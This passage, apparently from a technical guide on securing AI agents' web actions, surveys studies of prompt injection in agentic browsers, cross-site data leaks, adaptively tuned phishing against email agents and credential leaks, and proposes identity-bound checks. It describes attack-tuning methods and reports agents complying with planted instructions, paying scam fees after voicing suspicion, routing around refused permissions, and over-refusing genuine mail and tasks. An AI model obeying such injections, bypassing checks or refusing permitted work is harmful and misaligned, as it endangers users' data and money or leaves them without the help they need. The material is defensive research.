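|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes |
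| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four browsers have both abilities the attack needs, so their separation between websites is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. The ability in the second column also undermines using a password manager to keep passwords from the model, because an agent that can read a hidden field sees the password as soon as the manager fills it in.

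Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, in both directions between the outer page and the embedded one. However, their test prompt asked the agent to do what the page instructed, which makes the attacker's job much easier. The other three agents refused even with that prompt. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection. The experiment still shows that nothing in the browser itself stopped the transfer once the model complied.

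*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak private data from one site to another. The user first had the agent handle private data on one site, such as an airline or a pharmacy, and then gave it a harmless task on a second site, which contained planted instructions to reveal that data there. With GPT-5.5, Atlas complied in 99 of 150 runs, including 29 of the 30 in which the second site was a Google Form written entirely by the attacker. The rates are rough because the pages were imitations of real websites and each combination had only three runs, but they are far too high for an assistant that handles passwords.

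Data can also leak without an attacker. Wang and colleagues embedded one site in another and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarize the whole page in a text box. It copied data from the embedded site every time. The agent didn't do this when it visited the two sites one after the other with no planted instructions.

The agent's memory causes a delayed version of the problem. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents mix information from different sites in their chat history. They suggest that an agent might recognise a phishing page during the visit, but later give the user the fake bank's phone number from memory, with no record of where it came from. An attacker could thus plant a false name that a later check treats as known.

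Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which does this. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries those labels over to whatever the agent writes from it. If the agent tries to enter labelled data on a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. No leaks occurred in their tests, and tasks took 2–6% longer. The result depends on users reading the question before they agree, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that people often don't.

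Origin is also an imperfect guide to which transfers are harmful. *SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a different way of controlling what browser agents do with data, points out that many transfers between sites need no approval. A user may well want the agent to copy a flight time from an airline's page into a calendar. *SPIDES* also describes an attack within one social network, in which a private message contains an instruction for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. Both pages have the same origin, so SOPGuard's rule would allow the transfer.

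## Measuring strength separately from coverage

An identity-bound check is hard to fool, but it often can't return a verdict. For example, a package may have no provenance, or the assistant may not have a list of a company's domains. The designer therefore needs to measure both how often the check returns a verdict and how often an attacker gets past it when it does.

### Attacks that get through and genuine cases that don't

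A check's *coverage*, c, is the share of attacks on which it returns a yes or a no. Its *strength* depends on s, the share of those attacks that it wrongly accepts from an adaptive attacker with a stated budget. The lower s is, the stronger the check. All other attacks get an unknown verdict, and the assistant's policy lets a share a of them through. The share of attacks that succeed is therefore

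(1 − c)a + cs.

If the check reaches a verdict on a share g of genuine cases and wrongly rejects a share r of those, the assistant holds back a share (1 − g)(1 − a) + gr of all genuine cases. This assumes that the policy can't distinguish attacks from genuine cases when the check reaches no verdict.

The table applies both formulas to illustrative figures, with r at 1% throughout and g at 85% for the liveness check and 60% for the identity-bound check.

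| Check and policy | c | s | a | Attacks that succeed | Genuine cases held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness check, unknowns pass | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Liveness check, most unknowns wait | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 14% |
| Identity-bound check, unknowns pass | 60% | 2% | 100% | 41% | 0.6% |
| Identity-bound check, most unknowns wait | 60% | 2% | 10% | 5% | 37% |

The liveness check has full coverage of attacks but no strength, because the attacker makes sure the page loads, so every attack passes. It covers a smaller share of genuine cases because many honest sites block scripts. A policy of holding back every case the check marks as unknown therefore holds back 14% of genuine cases without stopping any attacks.

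The identity-bound check rejects nearly every attack it can judge, but 41% of attacks still succeed if the cases it can't judge are allowed through. Delaying most of those cases cuts this to 5% but also delays more than a third of genuine actions. If one action in 1,000 is an attack, the stricter policy delays about 1,000 genuine actions for each extra attack it stops. The delay may be worth it for large payments but not for reading the news.

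Designers can end up with the lenient policy by accident if their code treats "no objection" as a pass. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine failures in which a weak result was mistaken for a stronger one. In one of them, a release gate (an automatic test that decides whether software may ship) passed on the basis of checks it never ran. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have caught the mistake.

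The 5% figure also assumes that the attacker can't choose which cases the check leaves undecided, but attackers often can, for example by publishing a malicious package without provenance. The attacker then takes whichever route works more often, so the success rate becomes the larger of a and s, which is 10% with the stricter policy and 100% with the lenient one.

Research on repeated sampling uses "coverage" differently, to mean the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of many attempts. That share tends to rise with more attempts and is unrelated to how often a check returns a verdict.

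### Code coverage and planted faults

Programmers have argued for decades about how coverage relates to strength in software tests. *Code coverage* is the share of a program that its tests run. A test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault, so tests with high coverage can still miss many faults.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured both the strength and the coverage of tests for five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random sets from the developers' tests. A tool then planted small faults in each program, for example by reversing a condition, and they counted how many of the faults each set caught.

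The study used two scores. The first is the share of all planted faults that the tests caught, and the second is the share they caught of the faults in code they ran. Suppose test set A runs 50% of the program and catches 80% of the faults there, while set B runs 60% and catches 70%. If the faults are evenly spread, A catches 40% of all faults and B catches 42%. B scores higher on the first measure, although A is better at catching faults in the code it runs.

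In one program, a database called HSQLDB, test sets with higher coverage caught more faults in total but a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran.

Larger sets of tests cover more code, so Inozemtseva and Holmes also compared sets of equal size. The correlation between coverage and faults caught was then weaker, and for one program it fell from above 0.8 to essentially zero. They concluded that high coverage is a poor target, though a low value is a useful warning.

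Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, disputed comparing test sets of equal size in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). Developers don't aim for a set number of tests, and coverage and size rise together, so holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with faults caught. Other results are mixed too. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites a study of two large systems that found a moderate correlation in one and a strong correlation in the other.

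The dispute is about how well coverage predicts the ability to catch faults, and both sides treat them as separate quantities. What a test compares its results with also matters. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites a study by Zhang and Mesbah in which effectiveness correlated strongly with the number of assertions, the statements that compare a result with the expected one.

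The newest study shows most clearly why this matters for liveness checks. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for Java code with known bugs. When the models were given the corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches also caught more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was weak when they were given the buggy code.

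One bug made a function report identical texts as different if they were stored in different formats. A model read this code and wrote a test that expected the wrong answer. The test ran the faulty line but still passed, because the model had based the expected answer on the code being tested. A liveness check has the same defect, since its only evidence comes from the server it is supposed to check.

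### Three sets of attacks, and genuine cases to match

Biometric laboratories already test for accidental matches and attacks separately. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the rules by which the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies fingerprint and face readers. To test for accidental matches, the laboratory compares people's own fingers or faces with somebody else's record, with no attempt at imitation. At the strictest level for login devices, the false acceptance rate must be below 1 in 10,000. To test for attacks, the laboratory presents 14 kinds of fakes, and the device may accept up to 7% of attempts with each kind. According to the requirements, the false acceptance rate gives no information about a dedicated attack.

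The FIDO Alliance also counts unknowns sensibly. If the device never gets a usable reading, the laboratory counts a false rejection for a genuine user but no success for an attacker. This corresponds to a = 0 in the formula.

The designer of an assistant can borrow this approach with three sets of bad cases. The table gives examples for two weak checks.

| Test set | Check on a domain's age | Check on a package's description |
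|---|---|---|
| Accidental errors | Invented domains that nobody has registered | Invented packages that nobody has published |
| Known attacks | Addresses from last year's phishing lists | Packages that the registry removed for malware |
| Attacks that satisfy the signal | A copied login page on a domain that the testers registered two months ago | A test package whose description links to the genuine project |

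Only the last set measures strength. Litvak's one-domain emails were such a set, and they exposed the weakness of matching the sender with the link. The testers should use a private copy of the registry and a closed network, so that no stranger installs the package or visits the page.

Each attack also needs a genuine case with the same suspicious features, such as a new shop on a month-old domain or an honest programmer's first package, so that a check can't score well by rejecting everything.

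### Reporting results by budget

An attack budget should cover time, skill and access as well as money. BioID's *Liveness Detection Certification, FIDO Certification and PAD Evaluations* (2020) explains that FIDO's attack levels start with a printed photo and differ mainly in the time, expertise and equipment needed. A biometrics standard listed on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech product standards site, has a separate term for the acceptance rate "at the given attack potential".

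For the fake Northbank page, the results might look like this, using prices from earlier sections:

| Attacker's budget | Page loads | Separately registered domain, at least 30 days old | Domain on the bank's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour and a free hosting account | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| $10 and one day | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| $10 and five weeks | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
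| $3,000 and one day | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| A break-in at the bank | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

These checks follow fixed rules, so s jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the attacker's budget is large enough to get past them. For a check that relies on a language model's judgement, s rises more gradually, so the tester should report a rate for each budget and include the number of attempts in the budget.

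A January 2025 post on CAISI's *Technical Blog* shows how much the attacker's effort can change the result. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an agent built on an October 2024 Claude model against prompt injection. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on one group of tasks and tried them on another, where the best succeeded 81% of the time.

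Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate over five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than average. This is a good reason to report each task separately, as CAISI recommends. The harm also varied, since one task was to send a harmless email and another was to steal the user's files.

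### Email agents against an attacker who adapts

Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested assistants that handle email by tuning phishing messages against each one. The messages relied on persuasion and contained no hidden commands to the model. The attack started from a page of instructions for writing the emails and improved it over 25 rounds:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 proposes one change to the instructions.
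2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes some sample emails, and Opus rejects the change if they seem unrealistic.
3. Sonnet writes a new batch of 20 emails, about half of them phishing and the rest genuine.
4. The target agent chooses an action for each email and drafts a reply if it wants to send one.
5. A program scores the results, and the change stays only if the score beats the best so far.

The score rises when the agent fails to detect phishing, complies with it or confuses it with genuine mail. An agent counts as detecting a phishing email if it reports, archives or ignores it, or unsubscribes. It counts as complying if it clicks the link, provides the requested information or drafts an unsafe reply.

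All six agents detected every phishing email in a sample from old public collections and complied with none. The table shows what happened with new emails, before and after the tuning:

| Agent | Detected, before tuning | Detected, after | Complied, before | Complied, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 91.7% | 0% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 25.0% |
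| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each agent always chose an action, so coverage was 100%. Qwen missed 0% of the old phishing emails, 8% of the new ones and 100% after tuning. A designer who had tested it only on the public collections would have concluded that it catches every phishing email.

The tuned emails asked for a password or access key as if the recipient had already promised to send it, and put the request among routine status updates. Tan and colleagues later used authority and urgency instead in a general version of the instructions, and both agents they tried it on detected every email. These agents seem to recognise the usual signs of phishing, which an attacker can leave out.

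The figures are rough. Each one comes from about a dozen phishing emails, and the "after" columns use the same batches used to pick the winning instructions, which favours lucky batches. CAISI avoided this problem by testing its attacks on new tasks. The agents also chose actions without carrying them out. But the drop for Qwen is too large to be luck, and emails tuned against other agents also fooled it.

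Tan and colleagues then tried seven sets of instructions on nine other models, with 82 phishing and 58 genuine emails in total. Adding up their results for six of the models gives:

| Model | Phishing detected | Complied with phishing | Genuine mail reported as phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 0% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 99% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 7% | 3% |
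| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 30% | 5% |
| Qwen-Max | 6% | 79% | 0% |

The last column changes the ranking. GPT-5.6 missed no phishing emails but reported a third of the genuine ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost as well on phishing with few false alarms. The column understates how much genuine mail the models set aside, because it leaves out emails they archived or ignored. In one batch, GPT-5.6 handled eight of the nine genuine emails in ways that would count as detecting phishing.

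The attacker also never tuned any attacks against these nine models. Their results show how well they resist attacks made for other models, so GPT-5.6's 100% doesn't measure its strength against an adaptive attacker.

### What zero failures in a test can show

If a check wrongly accepts attacks at a rate p, the chance that it rejects all n attacks in a test is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is close to 3/n when n is large. So 300 attacks without a false acceptance rule out a rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Supporting the 2% figure for the identity-bound check would take about 150 attacks without a false acceptance.

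Claude Sonnet 5 detected all of the roughly 70 phishing emails tuned against the six agents, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 4%. The FIDO Alliance applies its limits for accidental errors to a similar upper bound, calculated at a lower confidence level, rather than to the observed rate. A device that makes no errors can therefore still fail if the test is very small.

This calculation works for accidents because future accidents will resemble the ones in the test, but an adaptive attacker looks for cases the test missed. If a check wrongly accepts a kind of page that makes up one in 10,000 pages, a random test of 300 pages will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

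The attacks in a test are rarely independent either. Three hundred copies of a login page on 300 new domains mostly repeat one experiment, so counting attackers makes more sense than counting attempts. If ten separate teams spend the stated budget and all fail, the chance that a similar eleventh team would succeed could still be as high as 26% under the exact formula. The formula gives no limit for a better team or a bigger budget.

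An agent can be vulnerable even when attacks tuned against it fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash's detection rate was still 100% after 25 rounds of tuning, but it detected only 64% of the emails tuned against Qwen. The general instructions, which Tan and colleagues wrote after studying what had worked on all six agents, also did better than the ones tuned against Gemini. The search probably stalled because Gemini rejected the early attempts, leaving the optimizer little information about which changes helped.

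A larger search finds more successful attacks. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model.

### Two checks that one purchase defeats

Designers often combine weak checks in the hope that an attacker won't pass them all. If two checks each wrongly accept 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 4% pass both. But if the same 20% pass both, the second check adds nothing. In general, the share that passes both is the first check's s multiplied by the second check's s *among the attacks that passed the first*. A tester has to measure the second value directly, because it can't be calculated from either check's results alone.

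For an adaptive attacker, the more useful question is what it costs to pass both. This is the cost of the cheapest plan that satisfies the two checks together, which may be no more than the cost of the harder one alone:

| What the attacker gets | Checks it satisfies together |
|---|---|
| A free account on a popular hosting platform | Page loads, certificate is valid, domain is old, domain is popular |
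| A new domain for $10 | Page loads, certificate is valid, domain is on no blocklist, sender matches link |
| The same domain, unused for five weeks | All of those, and the domain is at least 30 days old |

One free account can pass all four checks in the first row, so an assistant should count the four passes as one piece of evidence. The designer should group checks by what an attacker must obtain to defeat them and count each group once.

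Asking a second language model can have the same weakness. Emails tuned against Grok-4.20 also cut Qwen's detection rate to 16.7% and Kimi's to 33.3%, although the attacker had never tried them on either model. Claude Sonnet 5 still detected all of them, so it would have given a much better second opinion. That advantage might shrink if the attacker tuned the emails against both Grok and Claude, which Tan and colleagues didn't try.

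How the assistant combines the verdicts also matters. If it accepts when either check passes, an attacker needs to defeat only the easier one. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to calculate the error rates of combined biometrics from the final decision. A designer should measure combined checks the same way, using attacks that target the whole combination.

A second check adds the most protection when it forces the attacker to do a different kind of work. For a payment, the assistant could check the domain against the bank's own list and also ask the user to confirm the payee and amount on their phone. An attacker would then have to get onto a listed domain, for example by breaking into the bank's website, and also deceive the user.

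## Putting the checks in order and acting on the verdicts

After choosing and measuring the checks, a designer must decide when to run each one and what the assistant should do with each verdict. A strong check gives little protection if it examines a different page from the one the assistant uses, or if the assistant can proceed despite a failed check.

### The order of the checks

1. Take the address or name from a record instead of the model's memory. For a login or a payment, the record should be the user's saved accounts or an employer's list. For reading and citing, search results will do. The model can ask for "the electricity supplier" and leave a script to look up the address, so it has no chance to invent one.
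2. Confirm that the address is safe to request. Any request delivers the private data in an address, so this test has to come before the liveness check. An address passes if it was already public, or if it comes from the saved records and the model has added nothing to it.
3. Run the cheap checks, and use them only to reject. Liveness checks and blocklists quickly remove dead and known malicious addresses. A pass shouldn't count in an address's favour, because an attacker can get past all of them with one cheap domain.
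4. Require an identity-bound check before the assistant sends a secret, spends money or runs code. These actions are hard to undo.
5. Repeat that check at the moment of the action, in the code that carries it out. The code should act only on the exact address, file or amount that passed.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed login system for AI agents, likewise leaves it to trusted software to determine which site a credential belongs to.

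### Deciding what an unknown verdict does

The designer should settle this for each action before launch, so that an unknown verdict doesn't become a pass by accident. A reasonable policy might look like this:

| Action | What the assistant does after an unknown verdict |
|---|---|
| Reading a page | Opens it if the address was already public, and otherwise asks the user |
| Citing a page | Looks for another source unless it has read the supporting passage |
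| Installing a package | Doesn't install it, and looks for a version that somebody has reviewed |
| Logging in | Enters nothing, and goes to the saved address instead |
| Paying | Pays nothing, and asks the user for the payee's address from a paper bill |

In the last three rows, an unknown verdict never lets the action through, which sets *a* in the strength formula to zero. This also holds back some genuine cases, but the designer can reduce their number by handling each cause of an unknown verdict separately. The code can retry a check that timed out, and the user can add a missing company to the records once.

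### Mistakes that undo a good check

Four common mistakes leave evidence in the log if the assistant records every address it passed through, the time of each check and action, the name each program gave when it visited, and each verdict with its reason.

A redirect can take the assistant from a domain that passed to one that nobody checked. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) documents a Google advertisement whose landing page sent visitors to another domain after about a second. That domain hosted a fake shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. A script that stopped when the first page loaded would have checked the wrong domain. The code should check every address along the way and send nothing to a new domain until that domain passes. Passwords need extra care because status codes 307 and 308 tell a client to resend its request, including the contents, to the new address. In the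 logs, a missed check appears as a final domain with no verdict of its own.

The page can also change between the check and the action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on 14 such cases. In one, the user allowed a purchase up to $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. In another, a pop-up covered the button just before the click. All ten failed the price cases. Three handled the cases where buttons moved, because they chose a page element instead of a screen position.

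Jiang and colleagues tried remedies on one agent. Warning the model about page changes made no difference. A monitor that recorded changes while the model planned, and cancelled the action if there were any, stopped all 14 cases and shortened the vulnerable period from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. This result is less impressive than it looks, because every test page changed and the monitor cancels after almost any relevant change. Advertisements also trigger it, and they don't report how often it would interrupt ordinary browsing.

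A narrower test of the destination, payee and amount should cause fewer interruptions. It has to include the form's `action` attribute, which sets where the browser sends the data and isn't among the attributes Jiang and colleagues list. The destination logged at the check should match the one logged when the assistant acts, with only a short time between the two.

A third mistake is to use a checker that visits the site differently from the agent. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from popular sites under an ordinary browser's name and under the name of ChatGPT's page reader, changing nothing else. Under ChatGPT's name, 74% of sites returned the same page, 5% an altered one and 21% a refusal. Many sites refuse a visitor using such a name only when it can't prove its identity. Anthropic's real page reader received 77% of a sample of pages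 that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. A separate link checker may therefore return an unknown verdict for a page that the agent can open.

This mistake appears in the logs as two different responses for the same address within seconds. But a simple comparison also raises false alarms, and would have flagged 7.2% of sites in Chen and colleagues' data by chance.

The last mistake is a fallback that skips the strong check. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, a program first judged whether each task was feasible. On 14 tasks it used up its budget without reaching an answer and defaulted to "feasible". An attacker who can make a check time out can exploit such a default.

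The model may find a way around the check by itself. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused an agent several permissions, and the agent continued with a different approach. A rule against paying an unknown company therefore has to cover every tool that can make a payment. To find workarounds, the designer can search the logs for logins, payments and installations that lack a pass from the strong check, and should find none.

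### Instructions, trusted domains and a checking tool

Many designers give the model the relevant facts and tell it to be careful. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works with seven models and how many genuine tasks the models failed to carry out.

The agents held made-up passwords and personal data for 15 fictional services, and could open pages and submit forms. Each phishing page was paired with a matching genuine page and had one of eight flaws, such as a misspelled domain, a bare IP address, a certificate warning, or the right domain over an unencrypted connection. A *leak* meant that any of the data reached an unauthorised destination, according to the server's records. A *false refusal* meant that the agent submitted no form on a genuine page.

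In one setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the other, the agent sorted an inbox and nobody asked it to log in anywhere.

| Model | Leaks, asked to log in | False refusals, asked to log in | Leaks, sorting mail | False refusals, sorting mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 14% | 2% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31% | 7% | 2% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 0% | 9% | 55% |
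| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 13% | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 50% | 9% | 20% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 3% | 40% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 13% | 41% | 45% |

Every model leaked data in both settings. The false refusals in the last column look worse than they are, because an agent counts as refusing if it read a genuine notice and left the login to the user, who had only asked it to sort the mail.

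These figures average over four kinds of help. The next table separates them for the setting where the user asked for a login. Each cell gives the leak rate, then the false-refusal rate.

| Model | No help | General advice to be safe | Official domain and an instruction to compare | URL-checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% / 25.5% | 23.4% / 24.0% | 12.5% / 1.0% | 12.5% / 4.2% |
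| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% / 18.8% | 53.6% / 7.8% | 12.0% / 0% | 12.5% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% / 0% | 59.4% / 0% | 25.0% / 0.5% | 14.1% / 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% / 25.0% | 70.3% / 21.9% | 22.4% / 1.6% | 18.8% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% / 14.1% | 75.5% / 14.1% | 20.3% / 7.8% | 20.3% / 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% / 3.1% | 85.9% / 3.1% | 54.7% / 0% | 39.1% / 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% / 5.2% | 88.5% / 6.8% | 71.9% / 15.6% | 62.5% / 23.4% |

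General advice made little difference. Giving the models the official domain and telling them to compare it with the page's reduced leaks for all seven models and false refusals for five. Better evidence can thus improve security without making the agent less useful. The experiment added the domain and the instruction together, so it can't separate their effects, but the weak results of general advice suggest that the domain matters more.

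One phishing page in eight used the right domain over an unencrypted connection, which probably explains the 12.5% figure that appears three times for the two Claude models. An agent that compared only domains would leak on exactly those pages, and Ahmed and colleagues confirm that these pages got past the instruction to compare. An attacker would have to intercept traffic to exploit one, which is much harder than building a fake page. Without these pages, Sonnet 5's overall leak rate when asked to log in would be about 10% instead of 20%. A script could have caught all of them by requiring `https` as well as the right domain.

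The two small open models still had leak rates of 39% and 63% with the URL-checking tool. The tool could give them the right answer for most of the pages, but nothing in the code stopped them from submitting the password without first getting that answer.

### Finishing the task by a trusted route

Rejecting a phishing link doesn't pay the bill that the user may really owe. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested phishing emails about genuine tasks, with the real service's address available in the saved accounts or an earlier email. The agent succeeded if it logged in at the real address and leaked nothing. Across 672 such cases, the results were:

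| Model | Logged in safely at the real address | Leaked data | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 27.7% | 10.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.5% | 29.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.1% | 7.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.3% | 0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 5.7% | 19.8% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The "neither" column mixes good and bad behaviour. In a slightly larger set of 768 cases, Opus flagged the request 722 times, which many users would prefer to an unrequested login. Gemini ignored it 559 times, so its user might have missed a real bill.

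The form of the record affected how often GPT-5-mini recovered. It recovered in 38.1% of cases when the saved account contained the full login address, and in 17.3% when an earlier email gave only the domain. Permission seems to matter too, since it recovered in 54.2% of cases when the user sounded rushed and in none when the user urged caution.

The code can offer the saved address whenever it rejects a link, so the designer doesn't have to rely on the model to look for it unprompted. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls, does something similar. After blocking a call, it shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan so the agent can choose another way forward.

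### Suspicion that doesn't stop the agent

A designer might instead let the agent stop itself when it notices a problem. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* with a benchmark called Scammer4U. They built 91 scam websites and ran four models through about 7,500 sessions, with data that included a card number, a password and a US social security number.

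With no privacy guidance, critical data reached the attacker in 72.7% of sessions. A one-line reminder reduced this to 62.4%, a phishing checklist to 51.9%, and an instruction to stop and reflect before submitting to 49.4%. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between models. With the reflection prompt, the rate fell from 54.5% to 24.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 82.3% to 77.4% for Llama 4 Scout.

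Even with the reflection prompt, agents that had voiced suspicion of a site submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% for agents that hadn't. Agents may voice suspicion about the more obvious scams, so the difference doesn't prove that voicing it makes them safer. The 35.9% may also include sessions in which the suspicion came too late. In the session that gave the paper its title, Llama 4 Scout called the site a scam after sending the data.

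*ScamWorld* shows the order of events more clearly. Wu, Liu and colleagues rebuilt 363 scam websites from real reports and tested six newer models on them. In 220 of the 492 sessions where the scam succeeded (45%), the agent named a specific risk before taking the harmful step. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said wouldn't count towards the rental, and then paid it. Agents often gave the user's request as the reason for going ahead, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees.

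Wu, Liu and colleagues added one sentence to the request, warning that some websites may be scams. Successful scams fell by 24 percentage points, while completed genuine tasks fell by only 3. A designer should include such a warning, but it still leaves the decision to the model. Roy and colleagues conclude that the trust check has to run outside the agent's reasoning and intercept the submission itself.

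### Blocking the action in code, and what it costs

The verdict should therefore control the action directly. If the identity-bound check hasn't passed, the code that submits the form or starts the installer returns an error, whatever the model has written.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a block of this kind. Their program records where each file's contents came from and compares every consequential action with the user's restrictions. It can, for example, stop an agent from sending an auditor raw invoices when the user allowed only totals. They tested two small open models, with 120 attacks and 120 genuine tasks in each condition:

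| Model | Harmful actions carried out, no block | With the block | Genuine tasks completed, no block | With the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 6 | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 | 7 | 110 | 106 |

For Llama, the block prevented 46 harmful actions and lost four genuine tasks. At one attack per 1,000 tasks, the assistant would lose about 87 genuine tasks for each harmful action it prevented. The designer should therefore put strict blocks only on actions that can do serious damage. Blocking also does less harm if the user can take over a blocked task.

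Blocking unknown verdicts also stops some genuine tasks from being completed. Llama completed 86.7% of genuine tasks with no block and 83.3% with a block that had full records of what it had done. When the program had only partial records and blocked every unknown case, completion fell to 76.7%. Attackers can also adapt. A fixed set of adapted attacks raised the number of harmful actions that got past the block from 6 to 12.

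Vague rules cause more errors than specific ones. Without the comparison to the user's own restrictions, false alarms on genuine cases rose from 5 to 15 out of 120, and the program caught far fewer violations. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general-purpose rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

Blocking a tool call can even increase the number of tasks an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a few short Python tests, run before each tool call, had this effect because they stopped mistakes the agent couldn't have recovered from.

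### When to ask the user

Asking the user about every doubtful case would let more genuine tasks continue, but people soon stop reading the questions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they choose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through without the user looking at them, often because the user had turned the prompts off.

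The wording of the question also matters. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5% when the prompt also gave the exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. A version that summed up the consequence in one statement lowered it to 24.2%, although that further drop could be chance. Approval of genuine requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33.

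Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although on average half the requests they saw were unsafe. Users who almost never see an attack will probably pay less attention. Asking the user is therefore a weak replacement for a check that code can run.

The assistant should ask the user only about things the user knows and the code can't check, such as whether they owe this company $84. It shouldn't ask whether a domain looks genuine, because most people can't tell. If a check has definitely rejected an address, the assistant should explain why and offer the saved one, without a button to continue anyway.

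Designers can also remove the need for many questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding assistant showed 84% fewer prompts when run in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits the damage a program can do.

### Example: paying a bill from an emailed link

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the electricity bill that arrived by email this morning. The email appears to come from Eastgrid, an imaginary supplier whose real domain is `eastgrid.example`. It asks for $184 and links to `eastgrid-billing.example`, which an attacker registered last month. The user actually owes Eastgrid $84.

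| Step | Verdict | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Eastgrid in the saved accounts | Found, at `eastgrid.example` | Uses the saved address |
| Compare the emailed link with it | Rejected | Drops the link without opening it |
| Request the saved address | The page loads | Continues, but gives no credit for this |
| Check the final address and its certificate | Accepted | Opens the login page |
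| Log in with the user's passkey | Accepted | Finds a bill for $84 |
| Show the payee and amount on the user's phone | The user approves | Prepares the payment |
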